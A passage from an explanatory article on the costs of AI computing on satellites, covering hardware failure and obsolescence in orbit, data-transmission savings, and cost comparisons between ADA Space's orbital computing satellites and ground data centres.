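In a data centre on the ground, a technician can replace a broken chip within hours. Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that being in orbit multiplies the cost and complexity of such upkeep by 10 or perhaps 100. An eight-chip server running continuously for five years would have about seven interruptions at the rate Meta reported for Llama 3. Restarting the computer would fix some of them. The others could permanently remove part of a satellite's computing power, so its builder has to include spares or accept a gradual loss.

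Computing hardware becomes outdated even if it never fails. Nvidia's newest processors are rated at about eight times the FP8 speed of the H100, which went on sale four years earlier. A data centre owner can install new chips and keep the building, power supply and cooling, but a satellite operator has to replace the whole satellite and pay for another launch.

Short satellite lives partly solve this problem. ADA Space designs its satellites to last three to five years, about as long as many companies use AI chips on the ground before replacing them. But the operator then has only that long to earn back the cost of the whole satellite, including panels and radiators that might have worked longer.

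### Savings on data transmission

Sending less data to the ground can save an operator more money than free electricity does. Suppose a satellite takes one 300-gigabyte image a day and sends it over a radio link at one gigabit per second, which takes 40 minutes. If the ground station charges $10 a minute, each image costs $400 to send, and five years of daily images cost $730,000. That is almost 20 times the value of the electricity for a 10-kilowatt computer, and about 15 per cent of the average price of a satellite in ADA Space's order book. If a computer on board reduces each image to a short report, the operator saves nearly all of the $730,000.

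This argument supports putting small computers on many satellites, because sorting images takes little computing power. A computer as large as the Libra 32P's would earn back its cost by sorting images only if it served many imaging satellites at once.

Questions from users on the ground bring no saving, because their data does not start in space.

### What this means for satellites of this size

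Computing in orbit costs roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as the same capacity on the ground, according to the four independent cost models that Canales reviewed. Beals, who has reason to be optimistic about orbital computing, told NPR that he does not expect it to be cheaper than computing on the ground within five years. People on both sides of the argument accept that it costs more today, but they disagree about how quickly launch prices will fall.

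The cost gap for Group 02 is much wider than in those models. The eight satellites added about 45 POPS and cost an estimated 270 million yuan. Three DGX H100 servers with about the same rated speed cost around $1 million, plus perhaps $350,000 for their share of a data centre, or about 9.5 million yuan in total. The computing power in orbit therefore cost almost 30 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because the satellites also carry cameras and laser terminals, and the first units of any design are expensive. But these factors would have to account for nearly 90 per cent of the satellites' price to bring the ratio down to three.

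ADA Space could reduce the gap by building larger satellites. Every satellite needs its own radio, steering and flight computer, whether it carries 2 PFLOPS or 2,000, so a bigger computer lowers the cost of this equipment per unit of computing. This is probably one reason the planned training satellites are much more powerful than any the company has flown. Cheaper launches would reduce the gap even more.

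Until launch prices fall, the company has to find customers for whom being in orbit is worth the extra cost. DeepTech (2026), in *腾讯阿里商汤都来了，一座卫星星座为何惊动半个AI圈？*, considers satellite image processing and disaster response the most likely early uses, and lists ocean monitoring as another.

There is some commercial interest in computing in orbit. In July 2026, Sichuan province presented the Panda constellation (熊猫太空算力星座), a computing network whose partners, coordinated by ADA Space, include Tencent Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and MetaX. But DeepTech points out that signing an agreement is a long way from regular use, and that it is still unclear which industries will pay for the service. This can't be determined from ADA Space's accounts either, because they record income from selling satellites and data services but don't list computing time separately.
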